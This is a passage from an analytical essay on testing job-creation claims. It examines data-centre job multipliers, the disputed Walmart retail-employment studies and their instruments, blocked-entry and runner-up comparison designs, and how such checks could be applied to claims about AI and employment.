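These equations set no limit on the number of workers, so whoever runs the model in effect assumes that every person hired would otherwise have been unemployed, that wages and prices don't rise, and that no other employer is left short of staff. This may be close to the truth in a town with a closed factory and many people out of work, but it fits the American data-centre boom badly. The Economist reports an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent, and hourly earnings that rose in a year by nearly 8 percent among electrical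 contractors and by more than 13 percent in electrical-equipment manufacturing. Installation and maintenance jobs at data centres are advertised at about 40 percent more pay than comparable work elsewhere. Employers have to pay premiums like that when the people they want already have jobs. If an electrician leaves a school project for a data centre, the model counts a new job, even if the school opens late as a result.

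Economists can avoid these assumptions by estimating multipliers from what happened to local employment after an area's industries gained or lost business. Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland of the Upjohn Institute did this in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (2019), funded by the Pew Charitable Trusts. They found that high-tech industries have larger multipliers than others, perhaps close to 3 in areas that already have a lot of high-tech employment, which is lower than some earlier studies had suggested. They include the direct job in the multiplier, so 3 means two further jobs for each direct job. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary, *What are realistic job multipliers*, high-tech multipliers are higher only where high-tech clusters already exist, and multipliers grow when more local labour is available. The second finding makes sense if new employers in a tight labour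 market take workers from old ones.

ITIF mentions an estimate of 3.5 further jobs for every job inside a data centre, and the America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* credits the same number to the consultancy McKinsey. Including the direct job, that is a multiplier of 4.5, which is 50% higher than Bartik and Sotherland's figure for high-tech areas. A data centre could have a higher multiplier than an ordinary high-tech employer because it pays for so much outside maintenance per employee. But that argument needs evidence from finished data centres, and most of them are where land and power are cheap, often far from any high-tech cluster.

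### Amazon's Louisiana campuses, with the jobs kept apart

Amazon's $12 billion project in Louisiana shows how much a data-centre jobs claim depends on the multiplier. The forecast of 540 permanent jobs and 1,710 supported jobs implies 3.2 supported jobs for each permanent one. The table keeps the 540 permanent jobs fixed and changes only the multiplier.

| Further jobs per direct job | Supported jobs | Permanent total |
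|---|---|---|
| 3.2, implied by Amazon's forecast | 1,710 | 2,250 |
| 2, from Bartik and Sotherland's figure for high-tech areas | 1,080 | 1,620 |
| 1, for illustration | 540 | 1,080 |
| 0.5, for illustration | 270 | 810 |

Louisiana is not one of the country's technology clusters, so 2 is probably too high, and the permanent total is more likely to be below 1,620 than above it. Bartik and Sotherland worked from actual changes in employment, so their figure already allows for workers whom a new employer draws away from old ones, and a checker should not subtract them again. An input-output result doesn't allow for these workers, so a checker who starts from one does need to subtract them. Even if Amazon fills all 540 posts, it will have spent about $22 million for each, so the permanent staff will be few for the size of the investment whichever row is right.

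The construction jobs need to be counted in job-years, where one job-year is one person employed for one year. If 1,500 people worked on the site throughout a three-year build, that would be 4,500 job-years. If the average crew were half the peak of 1,500, it would be 2,250. The 540 permanent posts would overtake even the higher figure in the ninth year of operation (540 × 9 = 4,860).

The America First Policy Institute objects that construction jobs are not really temporary, since builders who finish one data centre move on to the next. That is a fair point nationally, because a workforce of about the same size stays busy as long as companies keep starting new centres at the same rate. But announcing those jobs again with every project counts the same people more than once. The objection is also little help to the parish that granted the incentives, since the crew takes its wages with it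 when it leaves. To work out what the project added, a parish official would need to know the payroll of the finished centre, the average crew size over the whole build, and how many of that crew lived nearby before the work began.

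## Walmart and retail jobs: two instruments, opposite answers

A multiplier is an assumption about how many jobs an employer brings to an area. Emek Basker and, separately, Neumark and colleagues tried to measure that number for Walmart using County Business Patterns data. In their simplest comparisons, both found that when a store opened, the county's retail employment grew by roughly 40 to 50 jobs more than it did elsewhere. After correcting for Walmart's choice of locations, Basker estimated a long-run gain of 50 retail jobs per store, while Neumark and colleagues estimated a loss of about 150.

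### Where Walmart chose to open

Selection bias can come from when Walmart opens stores as well as where. Basker (2007), in *The Causes and Consequences of Wal-Mart's Growth*, warns that a before-and-after comparison will also make Walmart's effect on jobs look better than it is if the company opens stores during temporary booms.

To test for selection, Neumark and colleagues took the ten states with the most openings in each of three periods and asked whether Walmart opened stores in the counties where retail employment had grown fastest over the previous five years. It did in 1983 to 1985, when one extra percentage point of annual growth raised a county's chance of getting its first store by 0.44 percentage points, or about 2.7 percent of the average chance. The estimates for 1988 to 1990 and 1993 to 1995 were also positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is fairly modest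 evidence of selection, and it concerns past growth, whereas the bias comes from growth Walmart anticipated.

Neumark and colleagues limited the comparison to ten states because Walmart had not yet expanded as far as Oregon in 1980, so the lack of a store in a county there didn't mean Walmart had rejected it. A study that Walmart commissioned from the consultancy Global Insight compared counties nationwide and found no sign of selection, which Neumark and colleagues attribute to the comparison group.

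### How an instrument works

An instrument is something that shifts who is treated, or when, and is connected with the outcome only through the treatment. Researchers can check the first condition in the data, but they can't directly check the second, which economists call the exclusion restriction.

In an invented example, Walmart is concentrating on region A this year and has barely begun in region B. Each region has 100 counties. Without Walmart, 40 counties in each region would add 220 retail jobs each and the other 60 would add 20 each, an average of 100. Walmart opens stores only in the fast-growing counties, 30 of them in A and 10 in B, and each store leaves its county with 100 fewer retail jobs than it would otherwise have had.

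Comparing the two regions gives the right answer, but simply comparing counties with and without a new store gives a badly wrong one. The 40 counties with a new store add 120 jobs each, and the 160 without one add 70 on average, so each store appears to create 50 jobs.

| | Region A | Region B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stores per county | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average change in retail jobs, all counties | +70 | +90 | −20 |

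The difference in stores, 0.20 per county, is the first stage. The difference in jobs, −20 per county, is the reduced form. The estimated effect of a store is the reduced form divided by the first stage:

−20 ÷ 0.20 = −100.

A county's region works as an instrument because it affects the county's chance of getting a Walmart but is unrelated to how fast the county would have grown without one. The calculation uses regional averages, so Walmart's choice of counties within each region doesn't bias the estimate.

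Now suppose factories are closing in region A, and this lowers retail job growth by 10 jobs in every county there. The reduced form becomes −30 and the estimate −150. Dividing by 0.20 turns an error of 10 jobs per county into an error of 50 jobs per store. The weaker the first stage, the more the division magnifies the error from any violation of the exclusion restriction.

### Planned opening dates

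Basker (2005), in *Job Creation or Destruction?*, used planned store openings as her instrument. Walmart numbers its stores when it plans them, so the numbers follow the order in which it meant to open them. She combined that order with Walmart's annual reports to assign each store a planned year. The instrument also addresses errors in the actual opening dates, which she had pieced together from road atlases, store directories and annual reports. Such errors usually pull a simple estimate towards zero.

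Basker found that retail employment rose by 100 jobs in the year a store opened. Half of that gain disappeared over the next five years as other retailers shrank or closed, leaving a net gain of 50. Wholesale employment fell by about 20 jobs, because Walmart runs its own distribution and doesn't need local wholesalers. The net gain across the two sectors was therefore about 30 jobs. The store itself employs more than ten times that many people. Basker puts the median new or renovated Walmart at about 400 employees, with 300 at an ordinary discount store and 425 at a Supercenter, the larger format that also sells groceries.

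### Distance from Arkansas

Neumark and colleagues used geography instead. Sam Walton opened the first Walmart in 1962 in Benton County, Arkansas, and the chain spread outwards from there. Walton wrote that each store had to be within a day's drive of a distribution centre, and that filling in one area before moving to the next let word of mouth serve as advertising. The chain reached California in 1990 and Vermont, the last of the 48 contiguous states, in 1995. *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and Economies of Density* (Holmes, 2008) also describes openings that radiated from the centre.

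Their main equation, in slightly simplified notation, is

ΔY = α + βΔW + γΔP + (year effect) + (county effect) + ε,

where ΔY is the change in a county's retail employment over a year, ΔW is the change in its number of Walmart stores and ΔP is the change in its total payroll, all per resident. The year effect absorbs anything that happened nationwide. The county effect lets each county have its own steady growth rate. Everything else that moves retail employment is in ε, and β is the number of retail jobs that one more store adds or removes.

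The instrument is distance from Benton County combined with year, because the county effects already absorb distance alone. A county 200 miles away was more likely to get a store around 1980 than in 1993, and the reverse was true for a county 1,200 miles away. Neumark and colleagues divided the country into rings, nearly all of them 100 miles wide, and let each ring have its own pattern over time, which produced 272 instruments. They stopped at 1995 because after that Walmart was mostly adding stores in areas it had already reached.

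The data cover 3,032 counties from 1977 to 1995, with opening dates that Walmart supplied. The simple regression gave gains of 40 to 55 jobs per store, depending on the sample and on whether the estimate covered all retail or only general merchandise, the branch that includes Walmart. With the instrument, the estimate was a loss of 146 total retail jobs per store, with a standard error of 48 and a 95 percent interval of roughly −240 to −53.

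From this they calculated that each Walmart worker displaced about 1.4 jobs at other retailers. An average store employed about 360 people, so if county retail employment ended up 150 lower, other retailers must have lost 510 jobs. With Basker's gain of 50 instead, other retailers would have lost 310 jobs, or about 0.9 for each Walmart worker.

The gap between the two studies is wider when they are compared over the same period. Neumark and colleagues' main estimate covers a single year, so it should be compared with Basker's gain of 100 jobs in the year of entry, and the two estimates are almost 250 jobs apart. When Neumark and colleagues measured changes over three years, their estimated loss grew to 224 jobs, while Basker's gain had begun to shrink by then.

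Neumark and colleagues' published estimate of 150 lost jobs fell to 103 when they left out counties that never got a store, and rose to 215 when they extended the data to 2002. Earlier drafts reported larger losses, about 200 jobs in 2005 (according to Basker) and about 180 in April 2006. All of these estimates are losses, but a reader who quotes "150 jobs" should also give the range.

One result fits badly with the others. The regression using the instrument estimated that a new store raised employment in general merchandise by only 18 jobs. If the store employs 360 people, rival general merchandisers in the same county must have lost about 340 jobs. Yet in half of the yearly county records, the whole branch employed 195 people or fewer. Even the simple regression found a gain of only about 54 jobs. Part of the explanation may be that the Census Bureau withholds figures that would reveal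 a single employer, so counties where Walmart dominates the branch tend to drop out of this sample. Neumark and colleagues warn that the withheld data may distort these results. Still, the gap between the estimated gain and the new store's own staff is a concern.

### The case against planned dates

Neumark and colleagues call Basker's instrument, planned store openings, unconvincing. Walmart plans stores where it expects retail to grow, so planned openings probably reflect the same expectations as actual ones. Dube, Eidlin and Lester (2005), who developed the distance instrument independently, raised the same doubt in *Impact of Wal-Mart Growth on Earnings throughout the Retail Sector*, writing that most of the selection may happen when Walmart plans its stores.

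In that case the instrument can make matters worse. Let A be actual openings, P planned openings and u everything else that moves retail employment. The errors in the two estimates are

simple regression: Cov(A, u) ÷ Var(A)

planned openings as instrument: Cov(P, u) ÷ Cov(P, A).

Suppose A equals P plus random delays from building work and zoning disputes. The delays are unrelated to u, so the two numerators are equal. But Cov(P, A) is then just the variance of P, which is smaller than the variance of A, so the instrument has a larger error than the simple regression. If delays make up a third of the variance in actual openings, the error is 50% larger. Neumark and colleagues analyzed a more general version in their 2005 draft, in which the instrument may do better or worse than the simple regression. It does better if Walmart often moves opening dates in response to local news after the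 planning stage, because planned dates exclude that part of the selection.

Their other objection is that a planned store can affect rivals before it opens, or even if it never opens. After Walmart announced plans for 40 Supercenters in California, supermarket chains in the south of the state tried to cut their labour costs, and a four-month dispute with their workers began in 2003. The first Supercenter there did not open until March 2004. Such effects would break the exclusion restriction even if Walmart had picked its sites at random.

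Basker concedes that planned dates can't correct for which counties Walmart chose, because a county without a store has no planned date. She dealt with that separately by leaving out very small and historically declining counties, which Walmart rarely entered. For the timing, the instrument is valid if Walmart couldn't forecast local conditions one or two years ahead, which is a strong assumption. Neumark and colleagues mention zoning and property development as things Walmart may have watched, and a big housing development is usually public knowledge well before its residents start shopping. The estimate is therefore probably too favourable to Walmart, by an unknown amount.

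### The case against distance

Basker replied that the distance instrument violates the exclusion restriction too. Neumark and colleagues had argued that counties at the same distance from Benton County lie on a circle, and that there is no obvious reason for a whole circle to boom or slump together. Basker objected that almost all major US population centres are 900 to 1,300 miles from Walmart's headquarters. This is overstated, since Chicago, Dallas and Houston are much closer, but New York, Philadelphia and Washington are all in that band. A slump in large eastern cities will therefore fall mostly on a few circles.

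Walmart reached California in 1990 and New England in 1991, and the recession of the early 1990s was especially severe in both. Some of the loss that the method attributes to new stores could therefore be due to the recession. Controlling for total payroll should remove part of the problem, but probably not all. Neumark and colleagues did test for shocks shared by nearby counties by dropping those within 100, 200 and 300 miles of Benton County, and the estimated loss grew slightly each time. But those tests kept the more distant counties, including those in California and New England.

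Basker (2007), in *When Good Instruments Go Bad*, ran a placebo test of the 2005 draft's method by applying it to manufacturing employment. A placebo test applies a method to an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. Walmart buys centrally, so one new store should do almost nothing to factories in its own county. The method nevertheless gave a large estimated effect. Her own instrument had passed the same test in her earlier work, with a small and statistically insignificant effect.

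Passing the manufacturing test doesn't show that planned opening dates are a valid instrument, though. The worry there is that Walmart foresees growth in retail specifically, for example from new housing, which needn't bring factories. The test is much better for the distance instrument, where the worry is shocks to a whole region's economy.

The published article includes a manufacturing test of its own.

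| Effect of one store, distance instrument | No separate county growth rates | Separate county growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Retail jobs | −167 (standard error 49) | −146 (48) |
| Manufacturing jobs | +161 (81) | −60 (73) |

Without separate growth rates, each new Walmart appears to create 161 factory jobs, almost as many as the retail jobs lost. Neumark and colleagues had expected a problem with manufacturing, because it clusters in regions with their own trends. With separate growth rates, the effect is no longer significant, and they conclude that Walmart does not affect factory jobs, as one would expect.

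Their test confirms Basker's objection to the draft. The 2005 version allowed each county its own level of employment but not its own growth rate, so it corresponds roughly to the left-hand column, which fails the test. The test supports the published estimate less than they suggest. The placebo estimate of −60 manufacturing jobs has a standard error of 73, which gives a 95 percent interval from about −203 to +83. That is compatible with no effect, but it is too imprecise to rule out a false loss of 150 manufacturing jobs, as large as the loss they report for retail.

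The retail estimate is better evidence for their side. Adding a separate growth rate for each county changed the manufacturing result by more than 200 jobs but the retail result by only 21. If regional trends were behind the retail loss, it should have shrunk much more. But these growth rates remove only steady trends, so they can't remove a slump that begins in 1990 and ends a few years later.

### Counties without a Walmart

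Basker also tested the reduced form, the direct link between the distance instrument and retail employment. If the instrument affects retail jobs only through Walmart, that link should be absent in counties without a Walmart. She found it in counties with and without a Walmart, with no meaningful difference between them, and concluded that other factors were most likely behind the results.

Neumark and colleagues did not repeat this test in the published article. The closest they came was leaving out counties that never got a store, which lowers the estimated loss from 146 to 103. A regional slump would produce a drop like that. The error it causes equals the slump's effect per county divided by the number of stores per county, so the error shrinks when counties without stores are left out. However, the standard errors, 48 and 35, are too large to show that the drop is real.

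Basker's test can mislead, however, even when the instrument is valid. In the invented example, the 70 counties in region A without a store add about 49 jobs each, and the 90 in region B add about 87. The reduced form among counties with no Walmart is therefore −38, because Walmart has opened in more of A's fast-growing counties and left the slower ones without a store. Shoppers also cross county lines, so a store in a neighboring county can reduce a county's retail jobs. By the end of 2005, 88 percent of Americans lived within 15 miles of a Walmart or a Sam's Club, the company's warehouse chain. Both mechanisms could make counties without a store resemble counties with one. They are unlikely to produce a match as close as the one Basker reports, but the manufacturing result is the stronger of her two arguments because neither mechanism affects it much.

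### How strong the first stage was

A valid instrument can still mislead if it barely predicts the treatment. Economists measure its strength with an F-statistic, which is about 1 when the instrument predicts nothing and, by a common rule of thumb, should be at least 10. In the Neumark study, F was 12.8 for the full sample without separate growth rates, but 4.2 with them and 3.9 in the smaller sample. The version that does better on manufacturing therefore has a weak instrument.

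Neumark and colleagues reply that a weak instrument can't explain their result, because it would pull the estimate towards that of the simple regression, which was a gain of 40 jobs. The true effect would then be more negative than −146. By a rough textbook approximation, the instrumented estimate keeps 1/F of the simple regression's bias. With F at 4.2, an estimate of −146 would correspond to a true loss of around 200 jobs.

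The reasoning is correct if the instrument meets the exclusion restriction, which Basker disputes. If it doesn't, a weak first stage magnifies the error, as with the factory closures in region A, and the error can go in either direction. A weak first stage also tends to make standard errors too small. With only the instruments for Walmart's initial waves of expansion, 58 instead of 272, the F-statistic rose to 7.8 and the loss fell to 97 jobs, significant only at the 10 percent level.

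### What the dispute settled

The two sides disagree about whether the net effect is positive or negative, but not about the gross figure. Each Walmart job displaced between 0.9 and 1.4 jobs at other retailers in the county, so a company's claim that a new store creates 360 jobs is far too high on either estimate. Basker also cites work by Drewianka and Johnson, who controlled for each county's own trend without using an instrument and found small gains. Neumark and colleagues answer that controlling for trends doesn't account for growth that Walmart foresaw.

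This evidence doesn't settle whether Walmart stores add or remove retail jobs. If Walmart could foresee local growth, Basker's gain of 50 is more likely to be too high than too low. But regional slumps may have exaggerated the loss of 150. Across the 3,066 stores open in January 2005, the published loss of 146 per store would mean about 450,000 fewer retail jobs nationwide, and Basker's gain would mean about 150,000 more. These totals are rough because they assume that each store has the same effect however many others there are.

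Neither total is strong evidence about employment as a whole. Neumark and colleagues suspect there was no overall effect in the long run, because workers moved to other industries. Basker couldn't estimate the effect on total county employment precisely, since 50 jobs are less than 1 percent of it. The data also count a part-time job the same as a full-time one and leave out business owners, so a shopkeeper who goes bankrupt isn't counted as a lost job. Later research on Walmart instead compared counties that got a store with counties that blocked one.

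### Checks to apply to AI claims

The first thing to check is the source of variation, meaning the reason that one firm or place got the technology earlier than another. Without that reason, a comparison between them can't provide an estimate of AI's effect. If a company reports faster hiring at the offices where it introduced AI first, but managers chose those offices because they were busy, the comparison has the same problem as the one with Walmart's stores. The comparison is much more credible if the order depended on something unrelated to how busy the offices were, such as the date an old software contract expired.

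The next check is a placebo test, which looks for an effect on an outcome that shares the likely confounding factors but not the treatment. Dube and colleagues used restaurants as their placebo and found no effect on restaurant earnings. Neumark and colleagues avoided service industries because a new store may change where people eat and spend. Similarly, warehouse staff are a poor placebo for an AI coding assistant if better software brings in more orders and the warehouse has to hire. Hiring in the two years before the purchase is a safer placebo, provided the firm hadn't already changed its plans in expectation of AI. The placebo's margin of error also needs to be small compared with the claim. If a firm says that AI raised employment by 5 percent, and the placebo estimate is 1 percent with a margin of 8 either way, the test can't rule out confounding large enough to explain the whole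 increase.

A final check is to estimate the reduced form, the instrument's effect on employment, where the treatment is absent. If a study's instrument is that AI vendors reached some regions before others, employment at firms in the early regions that never bought AI should not change with the vendors' arrival. This check can raise a false alarm, because firms that never buy may differ from buyers and may lose customers to them. A cleaner check is to run the same regional comparison on the years before the product went on sale, when no firm could have bought it. The effect should be close to zero, and a large one would mean that the early regions were already on a different path.

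## Comparing counties that got a Walmart with counties that blocked one

Besides using instruments, researchers can deal with Walmart's choice of locations by comparing counties it entered with counties it also chose but where local opponents stopped the store. If Walmart prefers counties where it expects growth, it expected growth in both groups, so the bias should mostly cancel.

Wiltshire applied this idea to Supercenters in *Walmart Supercenters and Monopsony Power* (2022, revised 2023). Monopsony power is an employer's ability to hold down pay because its workers have few other employers to choose from. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that works on inequality, helped fund the research.

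### The counties that kept Walmart out

Wiltshire started from the blog of Sprawl-Busters, which opposes large chain stores, and confirmed each case in local news reports and council minutes. Wiltshire found 39 counties where Walmart tried to open a first Supercenter and local opposition kept it out until at least the end of 2005. In Bedford Township, Michigan, for example, Walmart proposed a store in 2001, the township voted in 2003 against rezoning the land, and a lawsuit lasted for years.

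The treated group consists of 582 counties that got their first Supercenter between 1995 and 2000 and had between 10,000 and one million residents in 1990. Each estimate uses between 505 and 578 of them, because Wiltshire drops any county whose starting value lies outside the range of the 39 blocked counties. The employment figures come from the Quarterly Census. In 1990 the median treated county had about 18,200 jobs and the median blocked county had 32,600. The blocked counties are a much better match than the counties Walmart never tried to enter, where the median was 3,300 jobs.

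### Building a comparison for each county

A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated units built to match a treated unit's history. For each treated county, Wiltshire searched for the mix of blocked counties that most resembled it before its Supercenter opened. The match covers the outcome itself in each year from 1990 to 1993 and ten averages for the early 1990s, including population, unemployment and retail's share of jobs. No weight can be negative and the weights must add up to 1, so the method can't invent a county more extreme than any of the real ones. With employment set to 100 in the year before the opening, the effect in a given year is

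effect = Y − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w₃₉Y₃₉),

where Y is the treated county's employment, Y₁ to Y₃₉ are the blocked counties' employment and w₁ to w₃₉ are the weights.

Suppose the best match for a county is 50 percent county A, 30 percent county B and 20 percent county C, all of which blocked a Walmart. Five years after the opening, the employment index is 106 in A, 110 in B and 105 in C, so the synthetic control is at 53 + 33 + 21 = 107. If the treated county's index is 104, its employment grew by 4 percent, but the estimated effect of the Supercenter is −3 points.

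Wiltshire then lined the counties up by years since their Walmart opened and averaged the effects, giving counties with more people more weight. Lining them up this way avoids a bias that ordinary regressions can have when stores open at different times. A final correction adjusts for the remaining differences between each county and its synthetic control, using the blocked counties to estimate how much those differences matter for employment.

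### Retail jobs up, total jobs down

| Effect on employment after five years | 2022 version | 2023 version | 2023 version, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | +1.4% | +1.9% | +1.1% |
| All industries | −2.9% | −3.1% | −1.8% |
| Goods-producing industries | −4.5% | −5.6% | −6.2% |
| Service industries, including retail | −7.5% | −0.7% | +0.1% |

The retail gain is small and could be due to chance. In the 2022 version, the 1.4 percent gain works out to 36 jobs in the median county, which is close to Basker's estimate of 50 jobs per store. The loss across all industries is much larger and, according to Wiltshire's tests, unlikely to be due to chance.

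In the median treated county, which had about 2,500 retail jobs in 1990, the 2023 figures imply roughly 47 more retail jobs and 565 fewer jobs overall. An analyst who counted only retail jobs would conclude that a Supercenter creates jobs, even though the overall loss is more than ten times as large as the retail gain. A claim about jobs in a county therefore needs to count every industry. But that wider count also includes more changes unrelated to the store, such as a factory closure, so it requires a better comparison group.

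The two versions agree on the total but differ widely on services. The 2022 figures don't fit together, since no weighted average of −4.5 and −7.5 can equal −2.9. Wiltshire explains that each industry group gets its own synthetic controls, which is true, but it means that the choice of controls can move an estimate by several points. Equitable Growth's *How a large employer's low-road practices harm local labor markets*, published in January 2022, reports that earnings fell in both goods and service industries. The 2023 revision nearly eliminated the services loss, and its estimate for total earnings in services is small enough to be chance.

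The 2023 industry estimates don't add up to the total either. If goods producers employed a quarter of the median county's workers, roughly their national share in the 1990s, the industry estimates imply a loss of about 240 jobs, not 565. If they employed 40 percent, the loss would be about 385. This calculation is rough because the estimates are population-weighted averages, but a total loss of 1 to 2 percent fits the industry estimates better than 3.1 percent does. The uncorrected estimate of 1.8 percent is in that range.

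### Did Supercenters displace local producers?

Wiltshire attributes the losses to Walmart taking customers from local shops that had bought from nearby bakeries, dairies, bottlers and other manufacturers. Walmart stocked its shelves from national and international suppliers, and it pressed the local firms it did buy from to cut their costs.

This surely happened to some firms, but the estimated effect seems too large. A Supercenter employs about 350 people, so if retail employment rose by 47, other retailers lost about 300 jobs. The goods-producing estimate implies that local producers lost between 255 and 410 jobs. So for each job lost at another retailer, producers in the same county would have had to cut about one as well. That is a lot, because grocers already sold plenty of national brands before Walmart arrived. If producers had cut that many jobs, restaurants and other services should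 also have lost customers, yet employment in services outside retail barely changed.

Basker's placebo test assumed instead that a new store barely affects local factories. Under that assumption, the 5.6 percent fall among goods producers suggests that industry in the blocked counties was following a different trend. A researcher could decide between the two readings by checking whether the losses fell on bakeries and dairies or on makers of machinery and furniture, which don't supply supermarkets. Wiltshire couldn't do this because the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds too many county figures for narrow industries.

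The timing makes the second reading more worrying. For stores that opened between 1995 and 2000, the five-year mark fell between 2000 and 2005, when American manufacturing was losing jobs quickly. Wiltshire matched counties on ten averages, but manufacturing's share of employment was not one of them. A county full of textile mills could therefore be paired with a university town that had the same unemployment rate.

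### How alike were the two groups?

The 39 blocked counties include San Francisco and several university towns, among them Ithaca, Charlottesville, Gainesville, Lawrence and Morgantown. None is in Texas, Georgia, Alabama, Tennessee or the Carolinas. The median worker in the blocked group also earned more in 1990. Turning down several hundred jobs takes time, money and some confidence in the local economy, so places that do it may have better prospects than others. If so, the comparison would make Supercenters look more harmful than they were.

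Walmart also first proposed 20 of the 39 blocked stores between 2001 and 2003, after every store in the treated group had opened. Wiltshire argues that Walmart chose both groups by the same criteria and in the same period, but "the same period" is a stretch for about half of the blocked counties. Walmart may have become interested in those counties because they grew in the late 1990s. If so, their growth helped put them in the comparison group, and it would show up in the estimates as jobs that Supercenters destroyed.

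Other problems could make the estimated effect too small. Most of the blocked counties had one of Walmart's smaller discount stores or got one during the period, which probably hides part of the effect. Potsdam, New York, got its Supercenter in 2008, after residents lost in court. The data end before then, so the opening itself doesn't affect the estimates, but local shops may have been cutting back for years in anticipation.

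Only 39 counties blocked a store, so the true margin of error is probably wider than Wiltshire's tests indicate. To test for chance, Wiltshire pretended that blocked counties had received stores, estimated the effects, and drew 1,000 averages from the results. The real estimate for total employment was more extreme than nearly all of these averages. But each average combines hundreds of pretend effects from the same 39 counties, so much of the noise cancels out. In the real comparison, one booming blocked county can raise the benchmark for dozens of treated counties at once. Wiltshire also reran the analysis with a different estimator and found a 2.6 percent loss of total employment, but with the same 39 counties.

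In a second experiment in the same paper, Wiltshire compared counties that already had a Supercenter with 25 of the blocked counties after the federal minimum wage rose by 21 percent in 1996 and 1997. By 2001, total employment was 6.5 percent higher in the Supercenter counties. Wiltshire reads this as evidence of monopsony, since an employer that had been holding down both pay and hiring may hire more when the law raises pay. The result also counts against the idea that blocked counties always grew faster. But a minimum wage that directly affects only a small share of workers seems unlikely to explain so large a gain. If this kind of comparison can produce a 6.5 percent gap for other reasons, a 3.1 percent gap is weaker evidence than it looks.

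### Winners and runners-up for large factories

Wiltshire modelled the design on *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010), which tests whether a large new factory makes existing factories nearby more productive. For each new factory, the paper takes the winning county and the one or two runners-up from articles in *Site Selection*, a corporate property magazine. Productivity at existing factories followed similar trends in both groups of counties for seven years before the opening, then rose by about 12 percent in the winning counties relative to the runners-up.

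Patrick (2013), in *Identifying the Economic Development Effects of Million Dollar Facilities*, used documents from the time to check who the runners-up really were. She could determine this for nine of the last ten cases on the list behind the study, and the list was right in two of the nine. More than a third of the counties listed as losers were places the company was leaving. For example, when the manufacturer Everest & Jennings moved to St. Louis because its California site was losing money, the "runner-up" was the county it had left.

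A company's own account of the runner-up site also needs checking, because the company has a financial reason to name a rival it would never pick. When BMW chose Greenville, South Carolina, in 1992, the official runner-up was Omaha, Nebraska. Patrick found that BMW had wanted an eastern site, preferably in the South, and that Nebraska's offer helped raise South Carolina's from $35 million to $150 million. The more likely alternative was Anderson, also in South Carolina.

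Patrick then replaced the runners-up with similar counties 50 to 100 miles from each winner. Manufacturing output in winning counties rose by 21 percent relative to the magazine's runners-up, but by only 10 to 13 percent relative to the nearby counties. The new plant itself accounted for at least 9 percent of output, so little of the smaller gain could have come from other plants. A 7 percent increase in the number of factories disappeared when the nearby counties were used. The published article, *Identifying the Local Economic Development Effects of Million Dollar Facilities* (Patrick, 2016), reports that placebo tests favour the nearby counties as the comparison group and that a large plant brings only modest growth. However, the company may never have wanted to build in the nearby counties, which weakens the comparison.

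Even genuine finalists can differ. Glazer and Kumamoto (2020) found that firms choosing among finalists favour states with low corporate taxes, weak unions and right-to-work laws, which stop contracts from requiring workers to pay union fees. States with such policies may also differ in job growth. Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues found that the productivity gains from large plants spread to factories hundreds of miles away that belong to the same firms, so a local comparison would miss some of the benefit. However, these gains may not mean more jobs, because a more productive factory may need fewer people.

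New jobs in a county also don't necessarily go to people who already live there. *Who Benefits from Million Dollar Plants*, a study of plants from 2000 to 2015, found that counties that won a plant gained jobs in its industry, but people who already lived there were no more likely to be employed than residents of runner-up counties.

### Following people instead of counties

*Monopsony Power and Poverty* (Lehner, Parolin and colleagues, 2024) compares 4,688 people aged 15 to 55 whose county got its first Walmart Supercenter with similar people in counties that didn't get one. The data come from a survey that interviews the same American families for decades. Poverty rose by 2 percentage points, from a starting rate of 12.5 percent, and household earnings fell by 6 percent. The chance of working in retail rose by 1.3 points. The estimated change in overall employment was positive but too uncertain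 to distinguish from zero.

That last result doesn't fit easily with Wiltshire's 3.1 percent loss. Both could be right if people who lost work found it in another county, since the survey follows people when they move. But these comparisons use matched people instead of blocked counties, so they depend on the matched people being alike. Lehner and colleagues themselves found that, within states, Walmart chose counties that were more rural and less educated.

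The published version, *Power and poverty* (Lehner, Parolin and colleagues, 2026), puts the rise in poverty at 2.2 points, or 1.6 after accounting for differences in household formation. Poverty is measured by household income, so a 22-year-old who leaves the family home can become poor without a pay cut. If people in Supercenter counties set up their own households more often, some of the extra poverty reflects changes in living arrangements. The published version also replaces the 2024 wording that a Supercenter opening "leads to" more poverty with the safer claim that it "is associated with" more poverty.

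### Firms that chose AI and were stopped

A blocked-entry test of AI would start with firms that approved a purchase and then had to drop it, perhaps because a regulator refused permission, the product failed a security review, or a works council objected. (A works council is an elected body of employees that has a legal say over some workplace software in countries such as Germany.) The checker would compare these firms' later headcount with that of firms that approved a similar purchase in the same months and went ahead. Both groups wanted AI, so this removes much of the difference between ambitious and cautious firms.

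Whether the comparison works depends on why the AI deployment was blocked. A firm that fails a security review may have old systems and weak management, and might have grown slowly with or without AI. Comparing adopters with firms like that would make AI look better for jobs than it is. A works council is most likely to object where it expects layoffs, so the comparison could be accurate for the firms that went ahead but miss those where AI would have cut the most jobs. A regulator's refusal is more useful if the reason was unrelated to hiring, such as where the vendor stores its data, and if it applied to only some firms in an industry.

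Blocked firms also have to stay without AI. If their employees use chatbots on their own accounts, or the firms buy another product three months later, the estimate will be too small. It will be too large if an adopter takes customers from a blocked firm, because the same jobs are counted once as the adopter's gain and again as the blocked firm's loss. Wiltshire left out blocked counties in the same commuting area as the treated one, and a checker could similarly leave out direct rivals.

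Dated documents matter here for the reason Patrick found. A company that says it "nearly" bought AI should be able to produce the approved budget and the refusal.

Finding enough blocked firms may be the hardest part. Suppose yearly headcount growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is plausible for small companies. With 39 blocked firms, the comparison group's average growth would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. An AI effect of 4 percent would be too small to detect reliably, however many adopters the study included.

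## Comparing firms before and after they adopt AI

Few firms want AI and fail to get it, but thousands buy it a year or two later than others. Until they buy, these later adopters can be used to estimate what would have happened to the early adopters without AI. In the study by Ramp and Revelio Labs, Kharazian and colleagues compared early and late buyers using an event study, which gives a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each month before and after adoption.

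### How an event study works

1. Set the adoption date. Each firm gets one, and the analyst counts time from it, so month 0 is the month of adoption whether that was in 2023 or 2025.
2. Choose the comparison firms, either firms that never adopt or firms that have not adopted yet.
3. Estimate the gap for each month. The analyst takes the month before adoption, month −1, as the base and subtracts the comparison firms' growth since then from the adopters' growth over the same calendar months.
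4. Draw the gaps in order, each with its margin of error, from about a year before adoption to a year or two after it.

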